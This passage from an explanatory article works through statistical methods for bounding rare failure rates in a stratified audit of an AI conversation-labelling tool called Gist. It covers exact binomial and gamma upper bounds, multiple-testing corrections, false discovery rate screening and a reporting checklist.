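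Asiaee also used earlier failures to choose which interventions to try next, with importance weights to keep the estimation target the same. In one comparison, certifying a fidelity of 90% took a median of 3,800 trials with this adaptive sampling and 1,217 with plain random sampling. Asiaee concludes that adaptive sampling is better suited to finding failures. But plain sampling also had the lower median for showing that a poor abstraction's fidelity was below 70%, at 88 trials compared with 118. With only five runs per method, this second difference could be chance, but neither difference gives the Gist team a reason to change its allocation partway through the audit.

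A team may also want to keep testing until new kinds of failure are unlikely to appear. The probability that the next case contains an unseen kind falls during the test, because each kind found is no longer new. Bets placed early, while new kinds are still common, lose most of their stake, so Li and colleagues also average over bets that start at different times. They resampled 4,961 real coding sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. Over 3,000 draws, the true probability of an unseen kind fell from about 15% to below 10%, and their bound stayed above it throughout in 97.3% of trials. They stress that such a bound does not measure how serious an unseen failure would be.

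### What a few failures do to the bounds

Suppose the experts find no failures among the ordinary conversations, two among the borderline ones and four among the safety-relevant ones. The joint bounds, from the exact binomial formula with 1.67% for each stratum, are 0.41%, 0.77% and 1.08%. The weighted estimate of the overall rate is

0.99 × 0% + 0.009 × 0.2% + 0.001 × 0.4% = 0.0022%.

The usual methods would put a very narrow interval around this estimate. The normal approximation assigns no uncertainty to the ordinary stratum because the observed failure rate there is zero, so its upper bound is only 0.0043%. The bootstrap resamples the judged conversations, which include no failures from the ordinary stratum, so no resample can contain one either, and its upper bound is 0.0046%.

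If ordinary conversations failed at a rate of 0.1%, the overall rate would be about 0.1%, more than twenty times either bound. A sample of 1,000 would still have a 37% chance of showing no ordinary failures.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested normal and bootstrap intervals on simulated benchmarks. With 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, averaged over accuracies from 0% to 100%. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. The problem is worse for rare events. Bayer and colleagues cite simulations of weighted surveys in which normal intervals covered the truth less than 85% of the time when prevalence was below 2%.

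For unweighted data, Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one to the wider exact interval. But for an upper bound on a safety-relevant failure rate, the exact interval's coverage guarantee justifies the extra width.

Weighted data need another method, and Bayer and colleagues adapt one from the study of disease rates. Let x_h be the number of failures in stratum h. Each failure there adds W_h/n_h to the estimate, where W_h is the stratum's share and n_h its sample size. Let m be the largest of these values. Then calculate

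y = Σ (W_h/n_h) · x_h and v = Σ (W_h/n_h)² · x_h.

The upper bound is the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean y + m and variance v + m². Adding m amounts to assuming one more failure in the stratum where a failure counts most, which keeps the bound from being too low when that stratum has none. If no stratum has failures, the bound is about 3m, a weighted version of the rule of three.

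For Gist, m is 0.99/1,000, or 0.099%, and the formula gives a bound of 0.30%. The six failures barely change the overall bound because they are all in small strata. If one ordinary conversation had also failed, the estimate would have been 0.10% and the bound 0.47%.

| Method | Upper bound on the overall rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.0043% |
| Bootstrap within strata | 0.0046% |
| Korn–Graubard | 0.0058% |
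| Gamma | 0.30% |
| Sum of the joint bounds | 0.41% |

The third method, common in survey statistics, puts an effective sample size into the exact binomial formula, but calculates that size from the observed failures. With Bayer and colleagues' formula, Gist's 3,000 conversations would have an effective sample size of about 132,500, because the only failures seen have tiny weights. Limiting the effective sample size to 3,000 would raise the bound to 0.10%, which is still too low for a design that judged only 1,000 ordinary conversations.

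The gamma method has maintained its nominal coverage in simulations, but Bayer and colleagues do not prove that it always will. The joint bounds are wider and follow directly from the binomial formula. The team chose the joint bounds before the audit, so it reports those and gives the gamma bound only as a supplement.

### The worst of 2,000 labels

The developers also want to know which of Gist's 2,000 labels are least reliable. The audit can't show this because it included only 3,000 judged conversations, and many labels appeared once or never. The developers therefore test each label on its own set of 100 conversations, with a language model as the judge.

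Suppose the judge makes no errors and every label has a true failure rate of 1%. On average, a label fails once in its 100 conversations, but there is a 66% chance that at least one of the 2,000 labels fails six times or more. Reporting only that label would overstate its failure rate at least sixfold. About 730 labels would show no failures, and a developer who displayed only those would make Gist look perfect.

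The simplest remedy is to use the first test only to choose a label and then test that label on fresh conversations. The new result needs no correction for the number of labels the developers started with. Patterns noticed in the main audit, such as three of the four safety-relevant failures concerning drug doses, also need to be tested on fresh conversations.

A claim about all the labels at once needs the Bonferroni correction. To show that one label fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 clean conversations. To show it for all 2,000 labels with 95% confidence takes

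ln(0.05/2,000) / ln(0.99), or 1,055 clean conversations per label.

The number of conversations per label rises only by a factor of 3.5 because it depends on the logarithm of the number of labels. The total would be about 2.1 million.

Screening can use a weaker standard, the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those selected. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for SAE features related to the sentiment of film reviews. The SAE had 32,768 features, so many would appear related by chance. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature that has similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to sentiment, then selects the features that clearly outperform their copies. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, it selected 129 of the 512 most active features.

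If the artificial copies are realistic, at most 10% of such selections should be false, on average over repeated studies. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, which is a doubtful fit for activations that are mostly zero. The paper concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise, but a feature can also go unselected because the evidence is too weak. For Gist, this kind of screening could produce a list of labels to investigate, but it could not support a claim that any particular label is safe to rely on.

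### The report

Two published formats cover parts of what the team has to report. Asiaee's checklist for tests of circuits and similar claims includes the input and intervention distributions, an interval, the details of any adaptive sampling and a warning if the result was selected from many. For audits monitored as they run, *SIEVE* (2025) proposes a "Confidence Card", designed for datasets of code. The card records the number of items checked, the violations found, an anytime-valid interval and the current decision, and anyone can replay the calculation.

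The Gist team's summary could read as follows:

The auditors randomly sampled 1,000 conversations from each of three risk strata, which together covered last month's 10 million conversations with one version of the model. Gist's label misstated the user's purpose in none of the ordinary conversations, two of the borderline ones and four of the safety-relevant ones. With 95% joint confidence, the failure rates in these strata are at most 0.41%, 0.77% and 1.08% respectively, and the overall rate is at most 0.41%. These bounds cover only failures that the judges would recognise, and the judges caught 95 of 100 planted failures. The auditors fixed the criterion, sample sizes and method in advance and analysed the results once. The figures no longer apply if the model, Gist or the sorting rule changes.

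The next table lists what should accompany any rate of rare failures, with the entries for Gist.

| Item | Entry for Gist | Risk if the report omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | One version each of the model, Gist and the sorting rule | Readers apply the rate after an update |
| Target population | 10 million conversations from one month | Readers apply the rate to different traffic |
| Failure criterion | Wrong purpose, or a dangerous purpose left out | A lenient criterion passes for a reliable tool |
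| Sampling unit | One conversation | Repeated tokens or turns inflate the sample size |
| Strata and shares | 99%, 0.9% and 0.1%, sorted by a fixed rule | Nobody can recalculate the overall rate |
| Failures and sample sizes | 0, 2 and 4 in 1,000 each | A low average hides a poorly tested stratum |
| Sampling weights | 0.099%, 0.0009% and 0.0001% per failure | A few heavy cases may decide the estimate |
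| Judges' errors | 95 of 100 planted failures caught | Overlooked failures count as successes |
| Interval method | Exact binomial, one-sided, 95% jointly | Readers compare bounds that mean different things |
| Looks at the data | One, after 3,000 conversations | Stopping at a lucky moment lowers the bound |
| Number of claims tested | Three strata, all reported | The best or worst of many looks typical |
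| Data used for design | 150 pilot conversations, left out of the results | The audit tests choices on the data that suggested them |
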